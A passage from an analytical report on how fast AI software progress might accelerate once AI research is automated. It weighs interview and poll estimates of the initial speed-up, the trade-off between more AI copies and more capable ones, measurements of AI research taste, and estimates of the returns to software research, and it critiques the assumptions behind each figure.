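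The answers ranged from about twofold to twentyfold. One researcher thought that ten years of progress would take four or five, and another that 60 years of progress would take three. Davidson and Houlden put the geometric mean at 5. Without the twentyfold answer, it would be about 3.5. They double the 5 to get a speed-up of 10 for software alone, on the assumption that software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half. The exact figure is 9, because compute would keep growing at its old pace and the average of 1 and 9 is 5.

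Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. The researchers disagreed more about how much a large AI workforce could save by choosing and designing experiments better. One expected large gains from removing the communication problems of human companies, while another view was that companies already allocate their chips well, particularly for large experiments.

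The interviewers got less consistent results when they asked separately about four sources of gain: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. The researcher who expected a twentyfold speed-up overall gave answers that multiply to between 400 and 20,000. Another researcher's answers multiply to only about 1.4 or 1.5, although that researcher had expected at least a threefold speed-up. The sources of gain overlap, and most of the answers concerned only the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them doesn't give a reliable total, and the figure of 28 deserves much less weight than the figure of 10.

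The direct answers have problems besides the small sample. Forethought found the interviewees through its researchers' professional networks, and considers their views most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress. The question also covered years of progress, so an answer could include later acceleration or diminishing returns. One researcher thought three years of progress would take less than four months, but ten years of progress would take three or four years. That is a speed-up of about tenfold at first and threefold over the longer period. An estimate of the initial speed-up should use the first figure.

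### Working with a tenth of the compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland took a less direct approach. With the same total compute, a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. They therefore estimated how much of the extra speed would be lost from how much a shortage of compute slows people down today.

In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. Their median answer was 60% of their current pace, with answers ranging from 20% to no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% because they thought researchers at frontier companies depend more on compute. They extended this to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%. Researchers working at 30 times the speed with 22% efficiency would make progress about seven times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that having 30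 times as many researchers would triple that pace (90% interval: 1.5 to 6 times), for a total speedup of 21 times.

This is the research function in another form, with 7 × 3 in place of 5.5 × 2.8. Working at 40% of the usual pace with a tenth of the compute corresponds to α = 0.6. The unadjusted answer, 60% of the usual pace, corresponds to α = 0.78, which would make the gain from speed 14-fold and the total about 42-fold. So the estimate depends heavily on an adjustment for which Kokotajlo and Lifland had no data. Davidson and Houlden say the poll found that people would be 40% slower, which is the unadjusted answer, but the 21-fold estimate they cite assumes people would be 60% slower.

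The same six people estimated how much faster they would work with ten times as much compute, and the median answer was only 1.18 times as fast. If α were a constant 0.6, they would have expected to work about 2.5 times as fast. Their answers imply that losing compute would slow them down much more than gaining it would speed them up. If so, a single exponent can't describe both cases, and values of α based on today's conditions may overstate what a very fast workforce could do with scarce compute.

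### Adding up the gains item by item

Kokotajlo and Lifland also listed ways better programming could save compute. They assumed a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, and asked how much faster the whole process would go if people still chose the experiments.

The largest gain on the list comes from using chips more flexibly. Suppose a company's most important project gets 20% of its compute. Today, giving that project all the compute might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If coding took almost no time, the project could go about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this flexibility would speed up research overall by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments would multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and so would reducing waste, for instance by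 catching bugs before an experiment starts or stopping it once the result is clear. More informative experiments would contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland subtract a little because copies of one model may share the same blind spots. Their combined estimate is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

When they extended the list to the superhuman AI researcher, adding better judgement about which experiments to run, the total came to 417. They thought this was too high and preferred a forecast of 25, based partly on the polls and partly on the five interviews described above. The method fails for the same reason as the separate questions in the interviews. Seven more factors, each plausible alone, multiply to a number that even the people who chose them don't believe. This failure also weakens the case for the 5, which came from a shorter list of the same sort. In December 2025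 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and pointed readers to its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

### The range from 2 to 32

Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8, relative to the pace of software progress between 2020 and 2024. Their distribution is log-uniform, so there is a 25% chance each that the speed-up is between 2 and 4, 4 and 8, 8 and 16, or 16 and 32. They call this choice conservative, and the median is below most of the estimates in the table. The distribution gives a chance of about 27% that the speed-up is above 15, the figure from the research function.

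A median of 8 seems reasonable given the weakness of the evidence, but the estimates support it less strongly than their number suggests. Two come from the same five people, and the rest are largely guesses by a few authors who know one another's work. Davidson and Houlden also mention a thought experiment in which an AI company has a thirtieth of its researchers and each thinks at a thirtieth of normal speed. If that company would progress far more slowly than a real one, then having more researchers who think faster should help a great deal. The research function implies that the company would progress 15 times more slowly, but the thought experiment doesn't provide a separate estimate.

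METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast. The experts thought this more likely than not if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some of the superforecasters were much more sceptical. If compute keeps growing and accounts for half of progress, a threefold speed-up overall requires software progress to be five times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's range implies about a two-in-three chance of that, which is closer to the experts' view.

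### Gains that earlier systems will already have made

Davidson and Houlden themselves raise an objection to the idea that research would suddenly speed up on the day of full automation. If fully automated research would be 30 times as fast as research was in 2020 to 2024, the somewhat weaker systems that came just before may already have made it 10 times as fast, in which case full automation would only triple the speed. The earlier systems would also have found many of the easier improvements, so the new workforce would start with harder problems and less room for improvement than the model assumes.

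This objection applies most clearly to savings that don't require a complete AI researcher, such as catching bugs, monitoring experiments and writing code quickly. Companies can adopt these one at a time. The objection applies less to choosing research directions, if that turns out to be the last part of the job that AI systems learn to do well.

Davidson and Houlden built a variant of their model to address the objection. In this version, AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress at first, and the boost grows steadily over five years until it reaches a value drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. But because the variant starts from less advanced software, they also assumed more room for improvement and a stronger feedback loop. The period of rapid progress was more dramatic than in the main model, and they attribute this to the more generous assumptions. The variant therefore doesn't isolate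 the effect of weaker systems making the easy improvements first.

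## Whether gains arrive as more copies or as smarter copies

An AI company can use a better algorithm to run more copies of a model, to make each copy faster or to train a more able model. But some improvements make a model cheaper to run and no smarter, such as storing its numbers at lower precision or reusing earlier calculations when an agent rereads the same text. So even a company that only wanted smarter AI researchers would probably end up with more of them too.

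The number of copies and their speed are easy to measure, but how many ordinary copies a more able one is worth is much harder to estimate. Depending on that number, the same algorithmic progress could make AI labour on a fixed stock of chips less than double each year or grow more than fifteenfold.

### A trade-off for each tenfold gain

In the Redwood Research trade-off mentioned earlier, each tenfold increase in effective compute brings 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, expects each copy to also become more able, by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) within a profession. On a bell curve, someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone two SDs above is better than 98%. In a simpler version of the trade-off, each tenfold increase improves a copy's rank among professionals 20-fold, for example from the 1,000th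 best software engineer to the 50th.

Greenblatt's example starts with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Only a factor of 5 comes from thinking faster. Working around the clock contributes a factor of 3, better coordination a factor of 2, and adjusting the compute spent on each step another factor of 2. These multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50. At that speed, 20,000 copies provide the raw labour of one million people.

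The table applies the trade-off repeatedly, without rounding along the way.

| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Worker-equivalents | Ability compared with the best human AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 50× | 1 million | 0.5 SD below |
| 10× | 60,000 | 63× | 3.75 million | 0.7 SD above |
| 1,000× | 540,000 | 98× | 53 million | 3.1 SD above |
| 1,000,000× | 14.6 million | 191× | 2.8 billion | 6.7 SD above |

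Greenblatt considers a millionfold gain because he expects roughly that much from the first year of full automation. He rounds the increase in copies up to a thousandfold and the increase in speed to fourfold, which gives 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, or four billion worker-equivalents. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought use his trade-off to illustrate their own results, going from 30,000 copies at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times, so their figures are not a second estimate of the trade-off.

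Worker-equivalents don't measure ability. In the last row, effective compute has grown a millionfold but raw labour only 2,800-fold, because the rest of the growth has made each copy more able. The best person in a profession of two million is about 5 SDs above the median. In a typical research field, Greenblatt's copies end up about 6 SDs above that person, or 11 above the median. He thinks human variation probably extends no further than 7 to 9 SDs, so no human researcher would be a useful comparison.

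The two versions of the trade-off agree only over part of the human range. An improvement of 1.2 SDs is also a 20-fold improvement in rank for someone at about the 93rd percentile, but a 300-fold improvement for someone already 4 SDs above the median, because people get rarer ever faster towards the end of a bell curve. Greenblatt suspects that rank may be the better guide around the level of top humans, where standard deviations would predict faster progress than he expects, but he prefers standard deviations far above that level. He thinks the best Go program that anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and it would be hard for steady improvements in rank to produce a gap that large.

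### The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations

Greenblatt's main evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams with a known spread of human scores. GPT-4 scored higher, by between 0.5 standard deviations (SDs) on the SAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, which he summarises as about 1 SD. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. That works out to about 1 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute, or somewhat less if the factor was 30.

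OpenAI's first reasoning models fit the same pattern. In competitive programming and on a mathematics exam for strong school students, o1 scored about 1 SD higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored about 1 SD higher than o1. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt guesses that o1 used about ten times the compute of o1-preview.

Two other comparisons give higher figures. People whose brains are one SD larger than average (about 12% larger) have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in brain size would be about 20 such steps, or 6 SDs of IQ. After adjusting for differences between brains and models, Greenblatt estimates 2 to 6 SDs for each tenfold increase in training compute. The other comparison is with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that improved from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best with less than a threefold increase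 in training time. That suggests 2 to 4 SDs, though the figure might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search ahead during play.

The estimate of 1.2 SD is roughly the 1 SD from language models, raised slightly because of the comparisons with brains and Go. None of these comparisons involves research. Exam questions have known answers, and a model that gains an SD on an exam may gain much less at choosing a research project. The brain comparison extrapolates from differences of around 12% to a difference of 900%, and people with larger brains may do better on IQ tests for other reasons, such as being younger. Greenblatt describes the figure as perhaps a bit above 1 SD, with "huge error bars".

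Greenblatt also tries a method that doesn't use effective compute. He supposes that AI systems take two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 SDs. Five more years of progress at that rate would add 7.5 SDs, close to the 7.2 from six tenfold gains. But he made up the two years for the example, so the agreement adds little evidence. The method will be more useful once AI systems have crossed that gap.

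### Converting ability into copies

Researchers need an exchange rate to put ability into the same units as headcount. One way to express it is as the number of times effective labour doubles when training efficiency doubles and the stock of chips stays the same.

Counting only extra copies gives the lowest estimate of how much AI labour grows. Davidson and Houlden estimate that if training becomes four times as efficient, a company can run between two and four times as many copies of a model of fixed ability. Each doubling of training efficiency therefore adds between half a doubling and one doubling of labour.

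Davidson and Houlden estimate that, with ability included, each doubling of effective training compute is equivalent to 1.7 to 2.5 doublings in the number of copies, and they use 2. A model trained with twice the effective compute does more useful work for each unit of compute it runs on. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this improvement is equivalent to about 1.2 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2. Davidson and Houlden then add half a doubling for gains that come from better algorithms. A company that doubles its training compute normally makes the model about 1.4 times larger, so each copy takes more compute to run, but a better algorithm avoids that increase. They give more weight to the machine-learning experiments because these involve AI, but toy experiments are very different from research at an AI company.

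Cunningham and colleagues get a somewhat lower figure from their formula for effective labour, K × Q^γ. They measure capability, Q, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Each point multiplies Q by e, about 2.72. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so a one-point gain has the same effect as 16% to 35% more copies.

They also need to know how capability responds to better algorithms. Across Epoch AI's data on past models, a 1% increase in training compute goes with an increase in Q of about 6.5%, which means that a tenfold increase adds about 15 points to the index. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the exchange rate is

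0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1 at the low end and 0.3 × 6.5 ≈ 2 at the high end.

So each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would bring one to two doublings of effective labour. Both γ and the 6.5 depend on the scale chosen for capability. They would change if each point on the index multiplied Q by 10, for example, but their product would not.

The capability response of 6.5 is better measured than γ. Its main weakness is that it assumes algorithms and compute are interchangeable, which is false if new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. The values of γ come from a 2023 Epoch AI report on using more compute to run a model and less to train it. Cunningham and colleagues describe γ as a ratio of estimates from two separate studies, which used different tasks and generations of models. The values 0.15 and 0.3 are almost exactly 1/6.5 and 2/6.5, so multiplying them by 6.5 appears to do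 little more than recover the trade-off in the 2023 report. The result shouldn't count as support from two independent measurements.

A constant exchange rate makes sense if performance rises with the logarithm of both kinds of compute. Suppose a model's score on a test is

a × log(training compute) + b × log(running compute).

Doubling training compute then raises the score as much as doubling running compute a/b times, whatever the starting point. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes this pattern for running compute. Researchers had given language models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each test problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Between success rates of about 20% and 80%, each further percentage point required multiplying the number of attempts by a roughly constant factor. The essay also cites an early comparison on machine-learning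 research tasks, in which people gained much more from extra time than the AI models of the day did.

The exchange rate holds only in that middle range. Once a weak model has solved every problem it can, more attempts add nothing, so no number of copies can replace a better model. These experiments also used many attempts at the same problem, whereas a company could give each copy a different one. The exchange rate may therefore undervalue copies when there is plenty of separate work to do, and overvalue them when all the work depends on one hard decision.

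### Work that suits many cheap copies

Much of AI research divides into separate jobs. A company can have one copy hunting for a bug, another speeding up a piece of code, and thousands more trying small variations on a training recipe. Much of this work is easy to check, for example by measuring whether the code runs faster, so a company can tolerate many bad attempts for each good one as long as each attempt costs little. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems of this sort even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, though they still fail most complex debugging problems.

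AI researchers are also easier to add to a team than people. New copies can start with everything existing ones know about a project and read the same code and experiment records without months of training. This should make large numbers of researchers more useful than in a human organisation, although there are limits to how many can work in parallel.

Greenblatt expects companies to keep adding copies, partly because some tasks benefit from parallel work and gain little from extra intelligence. To get through many generations of models in a year, a company also has to keep its training runs short, which favours smaller, faster models.

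Companies could also use a mix of copies, with a few very able ones planning the research and many cheaper ones carrying it out. The value of another cheap copy would then depend on how much well-chosen work the able ones can supply.

### Research taste

The argument for quality starts from differences between human researchers. Greenblatt believes the best research scientist at an AI company can make much more progress than the median one with the same experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. People in the field often attribute the difference to research taste, which is judgement in choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

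In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, better coding gets experiments running sooner, but this helps less and less as an AI company runs short of compute. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it remains useful when compute is scarce. The project therefore expects taste to drive most of any self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. In the fastest simulated cases, taste improves faster than useful ideas get harder to find, which is enough by itself to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last.

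The model includes an estimate of how much more the top researcher gets out of the same experiments than the median researcher. Eli Lifland raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4 in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a revision of the project's forecasts. The other two forecasters chose 4 and 4.35. The three forecasters differ more on how quickly AI taste improves as effective compute grows, with values of 2.3, 2.69 and 3 on the model's scale. Higher values make the period after full automation considerably faster.

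Headcount is a poor substitute for this fourfold advantage. In the research function from the previous section, progress scales as the number of researchers to the power 0.3 when experiment compute is fixed. To go four times as fast, a company of median researchers would need 4^(1/0.3), or about 100 times, as many of them. This is consistent with Davidson and Houlden's "much more than 30".

The same reasoning gives a rough value for Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs. If the top researcher is the best of about a thousand, and so about 3.1 SDs above the median, each SD of taste makes experiments about 1.56 times as productive. A 1.2 SD improvement makes them 1.7 times as productive, which has the same effect on progress as six times as many copies. Combined with the 3.75-fold growth in raw labour, a tenfold gain in effective compute would multiply effective labour by about 22, an exchange rate of 1.35.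 That is within Cunningham and colleagues' range of 1 to 2. But every input is a guess, and the calculation assumes that taste improves as quickly as exam scores do.

Unlike some forecasts, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and engineering as one ability. Its author therefore considers it a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of how fast progress would be afterwards.

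### Measuring taste in AI systems

Until recently, claims about AI research taste rested mostly on impressions. Several groups tried to measure it in 2026, and their results conflict.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report the fastest progress, measured with *TasteVal*, a test that gives a model a fixed research problem. The model designs experiments one after another and draws conclusions from them, while a separate AI system writes all the code so that programming skill doesn't affect the score. A model that reaches the same result as an expert with half the experiment compute is scored as having twice the expert's taste. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The taste of frontier models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If this continued for a year, each unit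 of experiment compute would become 16 times as productive. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the annual gain could be anywhere from about 5 times to more than 100 times.

Lifland raised his estimates because of early results from this work, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on the test's problems. However, a computer can check the scores on these problems, and the researchers chose them in advance, so the test doesn't measure the ability to decide which problems are worth working on.

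AI systems do much worse at that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. A human researcher would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Opus 5 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would work. Even so, the same model can match experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem and do little better than chance at comparing proposals.

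*rTaste* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether a larger team makes up for limited taste. It had each model propose five inexpensive experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team of agents. On average, the teams' proposals were not measurably better. The choice of model mattered far more. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met the standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones. The evidence so far favours better models over more copies, although language models judged the results and a better-organised team might do better.

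### Copies that make the same mistakes

A team of copies may add so little partly because its members have the same training and tend to have the same blind spots. If one overlooks a promising approach, the others probably will too.

A standard result in statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company averages the judgements of n copies, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average is only as reliable as that of

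n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth just under two independent judges, and a million copies are still worth no more than two. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 raises the limit to ten. These correlations are only illustrations, and the formula applies to copies judging the same question. It doesn't apply to copies writing different pieces of code.

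In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers the lack of variety among copies a severe limitation of current AI systems. He suggests that a hundred copies of an AI as brilliant as Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models and found a related weakness in judgement, which producing proposals in bulk did not make up for. As a group, the proposals could draw on as varied a literature as human researchers do, and they shared many of the same tasks and methods. But they rarely arrived at the specific approaches that people went on to pursue, reaching only about 18% of the human level in matching those ideas. Expert reviewers, who didn't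 know which proposals came from AI, gave their worst ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the low match was not due to the models finding good ideas that people had missed.

AI copies may not always lack variety. Trammell points out that developers can alter an artificial neural network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain. By training copies differently, or letting them learn from different experience, a company could eventually build a team with more variety than a human one. It could also use models from several developers, although this helps only if their mistakes differ. Either approach takes work beyond loading the same model onto more chips.

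On present evidence, more copies help most when work is easy to divide and check, while smarter copies help most when compute for experiments is scarce and someone has to decide how to use it. Leading AI companies need both kinds of work. But the more their progress depends on experiments that need a lot of compute, the less we can predict its speed from the number of copies.

### What this does to the growth of AI labour

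The table applies each exchange rate to the same algorithmic progress. It assumes that training efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier central case, and that the stock of chips stays fixed.

| How ability counts | Doublings of labour per doubling of efficiency | Labour after a tenfold gain in efficiency | Annual growth of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all: the whole gain goes into copies | 0.5 to 1 | 3× to 10× | 1.7× to 3× |
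| Not at all: Greenblatt's copies × speed | 0.57 | 3.75× | 1.9× |
| Greenblatt's trade-off, with ability valued as taste | 1.35 | 22× | 4.4× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 to 2 | 10× to 100× | 3× to 9× |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.7 to 2.5 | 50× to 320× | 6.5× to 16× |

These differences compound. After three years, a company would have about five times its initial AI labour at the lowest rate and about 3,800 times at the highest, even though its algorithms and chips would be the same in both cases.

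A forecast that assumes effective labour grows in step with effective compute is using an exchange rate of 1. This underestimates labour growth if ability is worth as much as Davidson and Houlden believe, and overestimates it if extra ability adds little to research. Their model starts with training efficiency doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year. After counting the gain in ability, they estimate that software doubles every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year. They also use the exchange rate to estimate r, the returns to software research, so an error in it would affect the forecasts of both the AI workforce's size and whether its growth speeds up.

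## When the growth rate itself starts to rise

Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research and its stock of chips stays the same. Better software lets those chips supply more effective AI labour, and more labour produces better software. But improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Progress speeds up if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't.

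### Why the dividing line is at one

Eth and Davidson imagine a company whose AI researchers each write one paper a month, with each paper a small step of progress. The company starts with one researcher. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

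Now suppose the work grows by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. In the case between these two, the work exactly doubles each time, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

The returns to software research, r, measure how many times the software level doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. If each doubling of software takes three times the work of the last, r is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63. If it takes 1.5 times the work, r is 1.71. At the dividing line, r is 1.

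The same test applies to any process whose output becomes its input. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the example of human population, which for most of history grew faster as it got larger, because more people produced more food and more ideas about farming. Population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

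### The law of motion

Davidson and Houlden use a fuller version of this model, with experiment compute and a penalty for working in parallel. The rate at which software improves depends on the research going into it and on how good the software already is:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), where R = L^α × E^(1−α).

S is the software level, a is a constant, and R is research input, which combines effective AI labour (L) with experiment compute (E). As before, the exponent λ is the parallel penalty and α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The new exponent, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If software doubles while research input stays the same, the percentage growth rate of software falls by a factor of 2^β. With β = 0.25, which fits Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, it falls by 16%.

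Two further assumptions close the loop. Labour is proportional to software, because the software level is defined by how much labour the chips can supply, and experiment compute is constant. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

S^(λα − β).

With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, λα is 0.3. When software doubles, the extra labour makes research 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as fast, and the extra difficulty divides that by 2^0.25 = 1.19. Growth is then about 3.5% faster than before the doubling.

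The returns to software research are the ratio of the two exponents:

r = λα ÷ β = 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2.

If r is above 1, the labour effect is stronger and the growth rate rises. The ratio matches the earlier definition because, when labour grows steadily and experiment compute is fixed, software eventually grows r times as fast as labour.

### How quickly the doublings shrink

The law of motion gives a simple rule for the length of each doubling:

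next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here p stands for λα and is unrelated to the exponent p in the earlier general growth equation. It determines how strongly the doubling time changes, while r determines whether it lengthens or shortens. The company with the papers has p = 1, because its researchers never get in one another's way and need no experiments. With p = 1 and r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 9% longer if p = 0.3 and r is the same.

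Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before full automation. Their median initial speed-up, a factor of 8, shortens the first doubling to about 11.4 days. At r = 0.6, each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes about 3% less time, and the infinite series of doublings takes 11.4 ÷ (1 − 0.966), or about 335 days, in total. At r = 2, each takes 10% less time, and the total is about 115 days. The table leaves out the software ceiling, which would end the acceleration earlier.

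| r | Change in each doubling time | Days to 1,000-fold | Days to 1,000,000-fold | Days to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 230 | 1,150 | Never |
| 1 | None | 114 | 228 | Never |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 98 | 167 | 335 |
| 2 | 10% shorter | 75 | 101 | 115 |

In the first few months, whether r is above or below 1 matters much less than the size of the initial speed-up. A thousandfold improvement takes 98 days at r = 1.2 and 114 days at r = 1. Even at r = 0.6 it takes less than eight months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. Progress slows down at r = 0.6, but it takes about 15 doublings, or 18 months, to fall back to one doubling every three months. An initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8 would make every figure in the table four times as long.

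The later doublings at r = 2 are hard to take literally. The thirtieth would take about 13 hours, far less time than companies need to train a frontier model. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could make its runs a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. But shortening training in this way slows the growth in ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a minimum time for each round of improvement as a limit, and the infinite series still depends on there being no such minimum.

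### How Davidson and Houlden estimate r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing the growth of software with the growth of human research effort. The best data come from computer vision. Epoch AI measured how quickly the compute needed to train an image-recognition system fell, and used the number of researchers in the field as the measure of research effort. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

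Estimates for other kinds of software vary more. Eth and Davidson list 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for learning from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They also estimate about 4 for algorithms in general, though they put little trust in that figure. They get it by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

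Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision estimate | | 1.4 |
| Better software makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Hardware stays at one scale | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

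The factor of 2 is their exchange rate between training efficiency and effective labour, discussed in the previous section. The computer-vision data measure only savings in compute, but a company can use those savings to train a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 1 to 2 for the exchange rate. If the later steps are reduced in proportion, the final r would be between 0.6 and 1.2, and it would be above 1 only if the exchange rate is above about 1.7. Whether progress speeds up can therefore depend on the exchange rate alone, which is the least certain quantity in the previous section.

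The next factor, 1.45, covers fine-tuning, prompting and the software that lets a model use tools. The computer-vision estimate misses these improvements because they come after a model's main training run. Davidson and Houlden give no measurement to support the figure, and they note that such improvements may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

The first downward adjustment is needed because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, so they deserve only part of the credit for past progress. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, because they think the experiments that matter most are close in size to the largest training runs. Companies haven't been able to run more of these, since the largest runs have grown along with the supply of compute.

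Cutting r by a quarter is hard to reconcile with the rest of their model. With α = 0.5, labour and experiment compute contribute equally, so if the two grew equally fast in the past, holding compute fixed should halve r. Carrying that through the remaining steps gives a final r of about 0.8. The cut would be larger if experiment compute grew faster than the number of researchers, and smaller if the argument about the largest experiments is right.

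More chips may also have helped by letting researchers work at scales nobody had tried, where they could find easy improvements and use algorithms that work only at a large scale. On fixed hardware, they would run out of new scales to try. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, a doubling of efficiency every nine months, with an OpenAI study that found a doubling every 16 months at one fixed level of performance. But the studies also differ in method and period. Few researchers may still have been trying to reach an old level of performance with less compute, in which case progress at that level was slower than it could have been.

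The last adjustment assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling about ten orders of magnitude away, so a starting value of 1.7 falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. They expect about three such improvements by 2030, hence the 0.5. Both the distance to the ceiling and the straight-line decline are largely guesses. The adjustment also depends on when full automation comes. If it came after only one tenfold improvement, r would still be about 1.5.

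### How much confidence the estimate deserves

Davidson and Houlden assume their estimate of r could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They treat all values in that range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which implies a chance of about 58% that r is above 1. Eth and Davidson's range, after allowing for fixed hardware, is 0.5 to 2. *Once AI Research is Automated* puts the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50%. These figures come from overlapping authors and much the same data, so their agreement is little extra evidence.

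Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways. With the number of published papers as the input, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models was also above 1, but all the estimates were very uncertain, and together they covered values above and below 1.

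The second method used data on OpenAI since late 2022. The company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold. If two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, and spending reflects how much each input contributes, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. In logarithms, software growth was about 0.96 times the growth of research input. If compute is held fixed, only labour's one-third contribution remains, so r falls to about 0.32.

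That figure leaves out gains in capability and improvements after the main training run. Multiplying it by Davidson and Houlden's factors of 2 and 1.45 brings it back to about 0.9, before adjusting for hardware staying at one scale. Two methods that treat compute quite differently therefore give results close to 1, one above it and one below.

Both methods also measure research effort badly. Ideas spread between fields and from universities to companies. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a design feature that draws heavily on computer vision research, and a count of language papers misses that research. If academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies, total effort grew more slowly than the company data suggest, and the true r is higher. On the output side, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate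 was constant.

The law of motion may be wrong for such rapid growth. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within months. Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of the existing data would add little. They would rather see experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

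### A more general condition

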